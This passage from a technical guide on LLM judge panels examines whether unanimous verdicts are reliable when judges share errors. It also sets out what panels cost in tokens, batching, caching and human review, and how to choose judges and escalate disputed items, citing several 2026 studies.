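An aggregation rule gives a result for every item, however the judges voted. Many teams also use the votes to decide how far to trust that result. They accept the verdict when the judges agree and review the item when they split, usually by sending it to a person or a stronger model. This is worth doing only if agreed verdicts are right more often than disputed ones.

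### What a unanimous verdict is worth

The three independent judges in the earlier examples, each right 80% of the time, are unanimous on 52% of items, and those verdicts are right 98.5% of the time. On the other 48%, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one.

For any number of such judges, the odds that the majority is right depend only on its margin, the votes for the verdict minus the votes against it:

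odds = (p / (1 − p))^margin

where p is each judge's accuracy. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the version for a unanimous panel, in which the margin is the number of advisers. The same paper also has an example with 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. Two such advisers who agree are right just as often.

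The table compares these judges with the version from the section on shared errors, in which the three always agree on half the items.

| | Independent judges | Same verdict on half the items |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a unanimous verdict | 52% | 76% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are right | 98.5% | 86.3% |
| Split verdicts whose majority is right | 80% | 80% |
| Items with a unanimous but wrong verdict | 0.8% | 10.4% |
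| Panel errors that fall on split items | 92% | 32% |

Unanimous verdicts are wrong about nine times as often in the panel with 76% agreement as in the independent panel with 52%, although the higher agreement makes the first panel look better. If a person corrected every split item, 10.4% of the first panel's verdicts would still be wrong, compared with 0.8% of the independent panel's.

These figures average over passes and fails. If bad outputs are rare, a unanimous fail is much less likely to be right. With one bad output in 1,000, the three independent judges would all fail 0.05% of outputs correctly and 0.80% wrongly, so only 6% of unanimous fails would be right.

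### Agreement in real panels

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. On the 681 split items, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time, about four times as often. Agreement is therefore evidence that a verdict is right, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the judges' errors were independent. In that case, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

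The panel made 280 errors, 29 of them on items where all nine judges agreed. Reviewing every split item would have included about 90% of the errors but would have meant reviewing 68% of the items. On 22 of the split items, all nine judges were wrong but were divided between two wrong labels, so a reviewer would still have seen those items.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found a similar pattern with seven judges and 600 short programs, using tests to decide whether each program was correct. The vote was 4–3 on 98 programs, and the majority was right on 65.3% of these and 85.5% of the rest.

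The judges cast those votes without seeing each other's. Shu then showed each judge the other six verdicts, with excerpts from their reasons, and asked it to decide again. Among the 291 programs with complete votes in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. About two thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts had at least one dissenter before this exchange, but none had any after three rounds.

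Asking the judges to reconsider, without showing them any other verdicts, produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. A team that wants to use disagreement as a warning should therefore keep the original blind votes. Any further review also has to involve more than asking the same panel to reconsider.

Missing replies were another warning sign. After the first exchange, Shu dropped 277 programs because at least one judge's reply was unreadable, mostly because of a single model. The judges had originally split 4–3 on 31.1% of these programs, compared with 3.7% of the rest. A pipeline that drops incomplete items may therefore lose many of those that most need review, so treating a missing verdict as a disagreement is safer.

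Sending an item to a different model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the three language-model judges repeated most of Decider Choice's confident errors. When Jev, another cheap grading model, was confidently wrong, they repeated its error in 96.0% of their verdicts.

Human reviewers may disagree about the same items as the judges. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two people disagreed about whether an answer was correct on 27% of the items where two model judges disagreed. That was 8.4 times the rate on items where the judges agreed (about 3%). One person's label may therefore not settle a disputed item. Agreement between the judges doesn't rule out an error either, since they had about two thirds of their errors in common.

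### Repeated answers from one model

The largest body of evidence on whether agreement between repeated runs indicates correctness comes from models that answer questions rather than grade. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from three of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The participants drew 50 answers to each question, and Ding measured agreement as the share that matched the most common answer.

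The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows four of the GPQA results.

| Model | Sets of 50 with at least 80% agreement | Most common answer right, all sets | Most common answer right, high-agreement sets |
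|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, agreed with itself most often, but high agreement raised its accuracy by only 4 points. An application that automatically trusted its high-agreement answers would have been wrong on 48% of them. Nano's high-agreement answers were wrong slightly more often, but high agreement raised nano's accuracy by 10 points, so it was more informative for nano than for GPT-4.1.

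Some of the agreement had to do with the order of the options. Ding reordered the options for 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of them. If each question had appeared in only one order, 50 matching answers would have hidden this effect of order.

A smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement between models from different companies did not guarantee a correct answer either. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong on 14 of the shared questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as expected by chance.

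Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find out why wrong answers agree. They estimated how often GPT-4.1 models chose each option on a question, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in sets whose most common answer was wrong. A stable preference for a wrong option is therefore enough to explain most of this agreement. More draws would give stronger evidence of that preference, but they would not make the answer more likely to be right.

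Ding's error rates shouldn't be applied directly to judges, because answering a hard science question is a different task from grading. But a judge can also misread a rubric the same way from run to run.

### Raising an alarm only when every run fails

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a unanimity rule at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products serve millions of teachers. The company monitors its products with 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. Staff later review the flagged responses and decide whether to change the product. Most flags were false alarms. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures from a six-month period and failed to confirm 94% of them.

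The team changed sixteen of the evaluators to run one model with one rubric three to five times and raise an alarm only if every run fails the response. It also chose the judge model separately for each evaluator and made most of the rubrics more lenient. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response for three praising phrases close together, even if the response went on to correct the student's work. The new rubric fails a response only if praise dominates it.

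On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while confirmed failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that were confirmed failures, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

The panels probably account for only a small part of this. In an early trial on three evaluators, requiring three failing runs instead of one reduced flags by about 40%. The same reduction across all the evaluators would have left about 2,400 flags. Even if those included all 24 real failures, precision would have been only 1%. Rohlfs and colleagues also conclude from their logs that the rubric changes mattered most. Repeating a call removes random false alarms, but a rubric that counts praising phrases can cause the same false alarm every time.

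The final flags also give little support for the panels. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were malformed or truncated responses found by two evaluators that use a single run. The evaluators with panels raised 57 flags, at most 13 of which were real failures, so their precision was at most 23%.

A unanimous-fail rule can also miss real failures. If each run independently catches a failure 80% of the time, all five runs will catch it only 33% of the time. To check for this, the team assembled 570 responses with obvious violations, and the final evaluators caught every one. This test doesn't show how many borderline failures they miss. Split votes go into a separate record with lower priority. Rohlfs and colleagues say the unanimous-fail rule would be unsuitable for moderating live conversations.

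The size of the improvement is also uncertain, for two reasons. The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them, and it checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand.

### Accepting code only when every judge approves

Requiring unanimity for acceptance has the opposite effect, because any judge can then block an output. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested this rule on database queries. Six open-weight models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests, and the same models judged all 492 queries. Ullah and Serwadda tried every committee, from one judge to all six. They counted a query as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written query on ten databases.

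Each committee's score was Youden's J, the share of correct queries it accepted minus the share of incorrect ones it accepted. The best single judges had a J just under 0.4. Some judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones.

The best pairs and trios had a slightly higher J and still accepted nearly all the correct queries, which implies that they also accepted roughly half of the incorrect ones. If three judges each accepted 60% of incorrect queries and made independent errors, they would unanimously accept only 22%, so the judges were probably missing many of the same mistakes. Committees of four or five accepted far fewer incorrect queries but also rejected more correct ones. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since five independent judges that each accept 95% of correct queries will unanimously accept only 77%.

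The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. Ullah and Serwadda picked the six models best at writing queries, reasoning that teams would trust them more as reviewers. But CodeGemma 7B, one of the five best at writing queries, was the weakest judge. CodeLlama 34B had a J of about zero on its own queries, so its approval of them carried almost no information.

The false-accept rates are uncertain because five of the six models answered nearly every request correctly. Most of the incorrect queries probably came from the sixth model, and a committee that detects that model's mistakes may miss another model's. Ullah and Serwadda recommend testing a committee on the model whose code it will review.

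### Three judges and one decision

A unanimity rule can also amount to one judge's decision. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) initially required three judges to approve each question for a test of everyday knowledge about Taiwan. One judge approved 99% of the questions, another 92% and the third 36%.

One judge rejected 64% of the questions, so the panel could approve at most 36%, however the two lenient judges voted. Those two rejected 1% and 8%, so together they could remove at most another 9% of the questions.

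Huang and colleagues then tested ten candidate judges on questions with planted defects: a wrong answer key, a fact missing from the source text or malformed options. Every competent candidate caught all of them. The judges disagreed only on subjective matters, such as whether a question was interesting. The researchers replaced the panel with one judge that had passed this test and used it to check whether the source text supported each answer. It rejected 256 of 2,939 questions.

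### Testing the signal before relying on it

Checking only the disputed items is a reasonable way for a team with limited time to find errors, because those items contain more of them, but it is a poor way to estimate how many errors there are in total. Suppose a team has 1,000 items and assumes that every unanimous verdict is right. The table shows what it would conclude about the two panels from the start of this section.

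| | Independent judges | Same verdict on half the items |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed items checked | 480 | 240 |
| Errors found | 96 | 48 |
| Errors among agreed items, not found | 8 | 104 |
| Estimated accuracy of the majority vote | 90.4% | 95.2% |
| True accuracy | 89.6% | 84.8% |

The team would choose the worse panel. When its judges make the same error, they agree, so the error is left out of the check and the panel has fewer disputed items.

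Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two imperfect tests and re-test only the patients whose results conflict. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess tests without a perfect standard, says this "discrepancy analysis" is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

The solution is to label a random sample of agreed items as well as a sample of disputed ones. The panel's overall error rate is then

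(share agreed × error rate among agreed) + (share disputed × error rate among disputed)

The sample of agreed items has to be fairly large because errors may be rare. If 100 randomly chosen agreed items contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). With 300 items, that limit falls to about 1%. For alarms, unanimous passes and unanimous fails need separate samples, because a sample of mostly passes provides little evidence about the fails.

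The labellers shouldn't see the judges' verdicts. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound, had two people audit a sample of items on which two models agreed. The people agreed with each other on the location of more than 95% of errors, and the paper presents this as evidence that the models' agreement is reliable. But evaluators also need to report how often the people's labels matched the models', because agreement between the people doesn't show how often the models were right.

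*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers more of the possible cases. Without seeing the benchmark's labels, people relabelled items on which two judges disagreed, items on which both judges contradicted the benchmark's label, and a control sample on which both matched it. Relabelling these items can reveal wrong labels as well as wrong verdicts, but it requires a benchmark that already has labels.

Planted errors can reveal mistakes that everyone misses. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. The researchers selected 834 passages for further review, mostly because the human annotators disagreed with one another or with the judge, GPT-5. The selection also included 35 passages that should have contained a planted error but in which neither the annotators nor the judge had flagged one. A review of disagreements alone would have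 skipped these passages. The researchers didn't review a random sample of the other passages on which everyone agreed, so the number of natural errors that everyone missed is unknown.

The planted defects should include subtle ones, since every competent judge may catch the obvious ones, as in OpenTWBench. The test also needs items without defects, because a judge that rejects everything will catch every defect.

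Comparing pass rates takes almost no extra work and needs no labels. The two lenient judges in OpenTWBench would have agreed on about 91% of the questions even if they had approved questions at random at their usual rates. A team should therefore compare how often its judges are unanimous with how often they would be by chance, given their pass rates. It should also check how many results would change if it removed each judge in turn.

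The final test should use items that played no part in choosing the rule. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports such a test from Squoosh, a company that uses Gemini 3 Flash to predict which of two web pages will attract more customers. The model votes repeatedly on each pair, with the pages shown in both orders. On the pairs used to develop the method, unanimous votes had a kappa of 0.349 with the real winners. Of 109 new pairs, 33 had unanimous votes, and the kappa for those 33 was −0.100.

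Of those 33 unanimous predictions, 25 were right, but always choosing the newer page would have been right 31 times. The predictions matched those of an earlier run on all 31 pairs where both runs were unanimous. Thirty-three predictions are too few to rule out a useful signal, but they don't support the one that appeared during development.

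## What a judge panel costs

Providers charge for judges by the token, with one price for input (the instructions, the rubric and the text to grade) and a higher price for output (the judge's reasoning and its verdict). The bill for a panel is

cost = items × judges × repeats × orderings × criteria graded separately × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The part in brackets is the price of one call, and the factors before it multiply to give the number of calls. A team that uses three judges, both orders and three repeats therefore pays 18 times as much as it would for one judge run once. If the judges have different prices or write replies of different lengths, the team has to calculate each judge's cost separately and add them up.

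### A worked bill

On December 1, 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At these rates, a call with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.004 + $0.005, or $0.009. The table shows the total cost of three judges at this price per call when 20 models each answer 500 prompts.

| Design | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
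| One score per answer | 30,000 | $270 |
| Ten criteria per answer, in separate calls | 300,000 | $2,700 |
| Every model against a fixed baseline, both orders | 60,000 | $540 |
| All 190 pairs of models, both orders | 570,000 | $5,130 |

The last two figures are slightly low, because a comparison contains two answers. If the second answer adds 500 input tokens, comparing all pairs costs $5,700. Comparing all pairs also becomes expensive quickly as models are added. With 40 models, the cost of single scores doubles to $540, while the cost of all pairs roughly quadruples to $21,060.

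The choice of judge affects the cost as much as the panel's design does. At Anthropic's prices, the 30,000 calls in the first row would cost $13.50 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $1,080 with Claude Fable 5.2. At the September 2026 prices in OpenAI's *Pricing*, they would cost $30 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $1,350 with GPT-6 Astra. These figures are based on every judge writing 500 tokens per call, but judges differ a lot in how much they write.

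### Batch discounts and prompt caching

Anthropic and OpenAI both halve their prices for batch jobs, which run when the provider has capacity. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists a turnaround of within 24 hours for batches. An evaluation that can wait a day would cost $135 instead of $270.

With prompt caching, the provider stores the opening of a prompt and charges less for that text when a later call begins with it. The formula OpenAI gives customers for a call's cost has a separate term for cached tokens. For Sonnet 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.05 times the normal price.

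If 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens are instructions that every call shares, a call that reads them from the cache costs $0.00615. That would reduce the $270 to about $185, or $92 with the batch discount, which Anthropic lets customers combine with caching. Caching doesn't reduce the $0.005 for output, which is more than half the price of the original call.

### Grading a whole rubric at once

In the worked bill, scoring ten criteria separately appears to cost ten times as much as one overall score. Putting all ten in one call costs less, but the saving is smaller than the drop from ten calls to one suggests.

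*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured this using three low-priced judges on 1,021 texts, with 5,003 criteria in total. Each judge graded everything twice, first with one criterion per call and then with a text's whole rubric in one call. First-round calls averaged 2,200 to 2,400 input tokens and 170 to 850 output tokens, about the size of those in the worked bill.

| Judge | One criterion per call | Whole rubric per call | Saving | Output's share of the first bill |
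|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 45% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 44% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 19% | 79% |

The number of calls fell by 80%, but no judge's cost fell by more than 45%. Input tokens fell by about two thirds but output tokens by about a third, because a judge still has to generate reasoning for every criterion and an explanation of its verdict. In the worked bill, a judge that writes 500 tokens for each of ten criteria in a single call would cost $1,620, 40% less than $2,700.

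Most of the output was reasoning, which providers bill at the output price even when the customer never reads it. Reasoning made up 58% of Luna's output tokens in the first round and over 90% of Gemini's and DeepSeek's. Setting the reasoning effort to high instead of medium raised costs by 25% for Luna, 33% for DeepSeek and 108% for Gemini, but no judge's overall accuracy changed by more than 0.5 points from its original run.

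Caching was the other reason that separate calls cost less than expected. Luna's provider read about 80% of the input tokens from its cache. Without the cache, the first round would have cost $3.45 instead of $1.84. Each prompt gave the criterion before the text to be graded, so calls about the same text began with little more than the general instructions in common. Putting the text first could have saved more, because the calls could then have shared it too. The reported usage for Gemini included no cached tokens, so a team can't count on this discount until it appears on a bill.

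Evaluators usually pay for a separate call for each criterion so that a judge's view of one doesn't influence its grades on the others. In this study, grading the whole rubric in one call did not make the judges less accurate overall. Luna and Gemini gained about 1.5 points, but the gain came entirely from one set of essays, and they lost less than a point on everything else. However, Luna gave a different verdict on 24% of criteria after the switch, compared with 14% when it repeated identical whole-rubric calls on a smaller sample. A team should therefore use the same method throughout a comparison.

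The actual bill can also differ greatly from list prices. The researchers reached DeepSeek through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosting companies. OpenRouter charged 1.34 times DeepSeek's list price for the separate calls and 1.70 times for the whole-rubric calls. The evaluation software estimated the whole-rubric run at $0.91, but the bill was $3.40.

A judge that generates no text avoids the largest part of the cost. Jev, which returns only a probability for each permitted verdict, graded all 5,003 criteria for about six cents. It was significantly less accurate than a language-model judge in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in another 4.

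### Small judges instead of large ones

Panels first became popular partly as a way to save money. At 2024 prices, Verga and colleagues' three small judges cost a total of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. The call in the worked example would have cost $0.0046 with the panel and $0.035 with GPT-4 Turbo, or 7.6 times as much.

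Whether a small panel still saves that much depends on which single model it replaces. One such call to each of Haiku 5.5, Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost $0.0048 in total. A call to Sonnet 5.5 would cost about 1.9 times as much as that panel, and a call to Fable 5.2 about 7.5 times as much, again assuming that all the models write the same amount. That assumption was safer in 2024, before judges produced long reasoning. In the rubric study, Gemini wrote 3.8 times as many output tokens as Luna for the same criteria.

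*AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of grading the same work with panels of large and small models. Four AI agents attempted 75 tasks, mostly in science and mathematics, and two panels of five judges graded the results on pass/fail criteria. The "frontier" panel used large open-weight models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and the "compact" panel used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

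| Per criterion, all five judges together | Frontier panel | Compact panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.064 | $0.0019 |
| Output tokens | 23,000 | 5,800 |
| Total tokens | 28,400 | 11,200 |
| Criteria with a 3–2 vote | 9% | 31% |

The compact panel cost about 3% as much as the frontier panel, though the paper's abstract gives 4.2% to 5.6%. Both panels used about 5,400 input tokens per criterion, but the compact panel produced a quarter as much output, and its tokens cost about a thirteenth as much each. The frontier judges produced about 4,600 tokens each. At the prices in the worked bill, a call with that much output and 1,080 input tokens would cost $0.048, which would raise the $270 to more than $1,400.

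The two panels' majority verdicts matched on 84% of criteria on average, ranging from 76% to 90% across agents. Many of the differences disappeared when the researchers combined the criteria into task scores, and 70% to 87% of tasks got the same score from both panels. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score was 49.6% with the frontier panel and 37.3% with the compact one, while GPT-5.4's was about 15% with both.

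Looram and colleagues conclude that compact panels may be good enough for cheap monitoring of overall results but can't replace frontier panels where individual verdicts matter. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which panel was right when they disagreed.

### What repeated scoring buys

Another option is to pay for several scores from the same judge. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) tested this with three sizes of GPT-5.4. RewardBench 2 gives the judge a prompt and four answers, one of which is correct or clearly best. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and Lail counted an example as correct only if the best answer's average score was higher than every other answer's. The table gives costs relative to one score per answer from the full-size model.

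| Judge | Scores per answer | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight scores added 9.8 points for the full model and cost about five times as much as one score. Lail requested all eight replies in a single call and so paid for the input only once. Output made up about 57% of the cost of a single score, which gives a ratio of 0.43 + 8 × 0.57, or 5.0. Lail switched reasoning off, which kept the replies short. If output were 90% of the cost, as it might be for a judge that reasons at length, eight scores would cost 7.3 times as much as one.

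The first few repeats helped the most. Three scores reached 78.4%, achieving over two thirds of the full gain at roughly twice the cost of one score. Adding a sentence to the prompt about what matters for the type of task, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, gained 3.0 points for about 5% more money. With that sentence and eight scores, the mini model reached 81.5%, which matched the full model with eight scores and the general prompt and cost about a quarter as much.

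Much of the gain may have come from breaking ties. A judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 often gives two answers the same score, and averaging eight scores makes this rarer. Ties fell from 353 to 77 out of about 1,730 examples, and Lail counted each one as an error. If every tie had been between the best answer and one other, and had been broken by a coin flip, accuracy would have been about 82% with one score and 84% with eight. Repeated scoring therefore helps most when a team has to pick a winner for each prompt, since a team that only averages scores over hundreds of prompts doesn't need to break these ties.

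Adding a different model to the panel means paying full price for another judge, including the charge for its input, even if it makes many of the same errors as the first. Using repeats and extra judges on only some items can reduce the cost.

### Waiting time and failed calls

A panel takes as long as its slowest judge. In the rubric study, Luna took 859 seconds for its 5,003 separate calls and DeepSeek took 6,298 seconds, although DeepSeek had up to twice as many requests running at once. At those rates, the 10,000 calls each judge makes in the $270 design would take about half an hour with Luna and three and a half hours with DeepSeek. Comparing all pairs requires 190,000 calls per judge, which would take about nine hours with Luna and nearly three days with DeepSeek.

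Sending more requests at once helps only up to the provider's rate limit. Anthropic's limits depend on the customer's usage tier. The API for Decider, the other inexpensive grading model in the rubric study, allowed 10 requests per second, and this limit accounted for most of its running time. Some providers also charge more for faster results. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in a batch, $4 and $20 normally, and $8 and $40 in a faster mode, so the same verdict costs four times as much in the faster mode as in a batch.

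Failed calls add to both the bill and the wait. If a fraction f of replies is unusable and the team retries until it gets a verdict, it needs 1/(1 − f) calls per verdict on average. At the 24% failure rate in Ayyagari's pilot, that is 1.32 calls. The extra cost can exceed 32%, because replies that run to the length limit before failing are among the most expensive.

Larger calls put more verdicts at risk. Nine of DeepSeek's separate calls failed and lost nine verdicts, whereas five failed whole-rubric calls lost 24. In later runs, the researchers twice had to stop and restart DeepSeek V4 Pro after it produced nothing for about six minutes. Retrying doesn't always help. In Lail's study, a content filter refused some prompts outright, and the number of usable examples ranged from 1,700 to 1,746 depending on the judge and prompt.

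Developing the evaluation can cost more than running it. One pass over RewardBench 2 with Lail's recommended setup, the full model with eight scores and the extra sentence, costs about $120. Lail spent about $1,500 testing the alternatives.

### Human review

Human review is often the largest expense. Suppose a reviewer earns $40 an hour and needs three minutes per item. Each review then costs $2, about 74 times the $0.027 per item for three judges in the worked bill. Checking a random sample of 300 items on which the judges agreed, enough to show that errors among such items are rare, would cost $600. That is more than twice the bill for having the judges grade all 10,000 answers.

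At this price, a cheap panel can cost more in total than an expensive one. The table applies the price to 1,000 criteria from *AsymmetryZero*, assuming a person reviews every 3–2 vote.

| | Frontier panel | Compact panel |
|---|---|---|
| Judge calls | $64 | $2 |
| Items to review | 89 | 307 |
| Human review | $178 | $614 |
| Total | $242 | $616 |

The compact panel saves $62 on calls but adds $436 in reviews. It would be cheaper overall if each review cost less than about 28 cents. Both panels would still need a random check of the items on which their judges agree.

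## Choosing which judges to call and when to stop

A team can reduce these costs by leaving out some judges and calling expensive ones only on some items. Both decisions depend on how much a judge would add to the verdicts the team already has.

### The value of one more judge

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, define a judge's value as the error it removes, given the judges already called. Let the reference label be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. For each pattern of verdicts, such as "A passes and B fails", the best prediction is the share of outputs with that pattern that are good. If R(S) is the mean squared difference between prediction and label for a panel S, the value of adding judge j is

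g(j | S) = R(S) − R(S with j)

The table applies this to judges that are each right 80% of the time, when half the outputs are good.

| Judges called | Squared error | Removed by the last judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | |
| One | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| Two, with independent errors | 0.118 | 0.042 |
| Three, with independent errors | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| Two, the second a copy of the first | 0.160 | 0 |

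If two independent judges are each right 80% of the time, using both doesn't raise the accuracy of the best guess above 80%, because when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The second judge does help identify which verdicts are reliable, since a verdict is 94% likely to be right when the judges agree and 50% likely when they disagree.

If a team knew exactly what every pattern of verdicts implied, adding a judge could never make its predictions worse, because it could ignore that judge's verdicts. But a team with only a small labelled sample predicts poorly for rare patterns, and another judge can increase its error on new items.

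To take the price into account, the team calls a judge only if

g(j | S) − λc > τ

where c is the judge's price, λ converts price into units of error, and τ is the smallest gain worth having. The team has to choose λ and τ, since they depend on how much a wrong verdict would cost it.

### Copies, complements and specialists

Zhu, Xie and Rao turn this rule into a procedure:

1. Label a set of items, run every candidate judge on it once, and divide it into parts for fitting, validation and a final test.
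2. On the fitting part, calculate the prediction for each pattern of verdicts.
3. On the validation part, measure how much each unused judge would reduce the error. Add the best one if its gain, less its price, exceeds the threshold, and repeat.
4. When no judge clears the threshold for all items, keep the chosen judges and run the same search within each *slice*, a group of items such as one type of question.
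5. When no judge clears the threshold in any slice either, stop. Refit the predictions and check the plan once on the test part.

A *complement* reduces the error across all items, so the team calls it on every item. A *specialist* is worth its price mainly on one subset of items, so the team calls it only there. A *copy* adds too little on any subset to be worth its price. These roles depend on the rest of the panel, so a good judge becomes a copy once the team has called another that makes the same errors.

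The team must be able to tell whether an item belongs to a slice before it calls the specialist. Human labels can't define the slice, because new items don't have them. If identifying the slice takes another model call, the price of that call adds to the total.

The experiments used up to seven judges, six of them open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and the seventh DeepSeek V4 Flash. The threshold was 0.005, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data. The last column shows the best method that called every judge and learned how to combine the verdicts. One unit of cost is one call to a language model.

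| Test set | Error, best single judge | Error (cost), selected judges | Error (cost), all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena100K | 0.2321 | 0.2321 (1.0) | 0.2286 (7.0) |
| SummEval | 0.0450 | 0.0450 (1.0) | 0.0446 (7.0) |
| Hard GSM8K rationales | 0.2350 | 0.2137 (2.9) | 0.1963 (6.1) |
| LLMBar | 0.2180 | 0.1884 (3.5) | 0.1804 (7.0) |
| RewardBench | 0.0308 | 0.0291 (1.8) | 0.0201 (7.0) |
| MATH-500 | 0.0731 | 0.0678 (1.7) | 0.0536 (5.0) |

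On Arena100K, a set of human votes between chatbot answers, and on SummEval, the procedure kept one judge. Calling all six other judges as well would have reduced the error by 0.0035 on Arena100K and 0.0004 on SummEval, both below the threshold for adding a single judge.

About three judges were enough to match the accuracy of a simple panel of all the judges on the GSM8K rationales, where judges decide whether the reasoning behind a mathematics answer is valid. They were right on 68.4% of items, compared with 66.7% for that panel and 62.5% for the best single judge. But the learned combination of all the judges had a clearly lower squared error.

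Calling every judge also gave the lowest error on RewardBench and MATH-500, 31% and 21% lower, respectively, than calling only the selected judges. The study doesn't report results for the selected judges with the same, better method of combining verdicts, so some of the improvement may come from that method.

To test how the procedure handles copies, the researchers added four exact duplicates of one judge to the LLMBar panel, and the procedure ignored them. A method that weights judges by estimated reliability, as Dawid and Skene's does, made 11 calls instead of 7, and its error rose from 0.206 to 0.286 because it counted the duplicated votes as extra evidence. Judges that merely share many errors would be a harder test, because exact duplicates are the easiest copies to detect.

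The choice of specialists was unstable. On LLMBar, even the most frequent pairings of a judge with a slice appeared in only five or six of the ten splits. Raising the threshold on LLMBar from 0.005 to 0.02 reduced the average number of calls from 3.5 to 2.0 and also reduced the error, so some judges added at the lower threshold made the predictions worse. On GSM8K, RewardBench and MATH-500, simpler ways of choosing a panel at a similar cost did slightly better than this procedure. A team should repeat the search on several splits and keep only the judges that recur.

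### Escalating when cheap judges disagree

A team can also decide item by item. *Escalation* means sending an item to a stronger judge or a person because the first verdicts are in doubt. Suppose two cheap judges cost $0.001 each per item and a strong judge costs $0.02. The cheap judges grade everything, and the strong judge grades only the 15% of items on which they split. The average cost per item is

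2 × $0.001 + 0.15 × $0.02 = $0.005

which is 75% less than using the strong judge throughout.

But if the cheap judges agree on a wrong verdict for 6% of items, those items never go to the strong judge. Even if it settled every split correctly, at most 94% of the final verdicts would be right. If the strong judge alone would be right 97% of the time, then on 10,000 items escalation saves $150 and causes at least 300 more errors, a saving of at most 50 cents per extra error.

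Cost per item is a misleading guide to which cheap judges to pair. If the second judge were a copy of the first, the two would never disagree, so the cost would fall to $0.002 per item, but all of the first judge's errors would remain. Pairing different models may do little better, since the three language-model judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors.

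The strong judge also has to be better on the team's own items. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared older models using prompts designed to reduce bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about $0.001 per verdict and agreed with the reference 71.0% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $0.015 and agreed 69.5% of the time. Escalating from Gemini to Claude would have cost more without an evident gain.

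### Escalating when a judge is unsure

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, escalate on a judge's confidence instead, and use human labels to decide how much confidence is enough. The team accepts a verdict only if the confidence is at least λ. The method chooses λ so that

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here α is the rate of disagreement the team will tolerate, and δ is the risk that an unlucky sample of labels led to a bad threshold. Where several people labelled an item, their majority counts as the human verdict.

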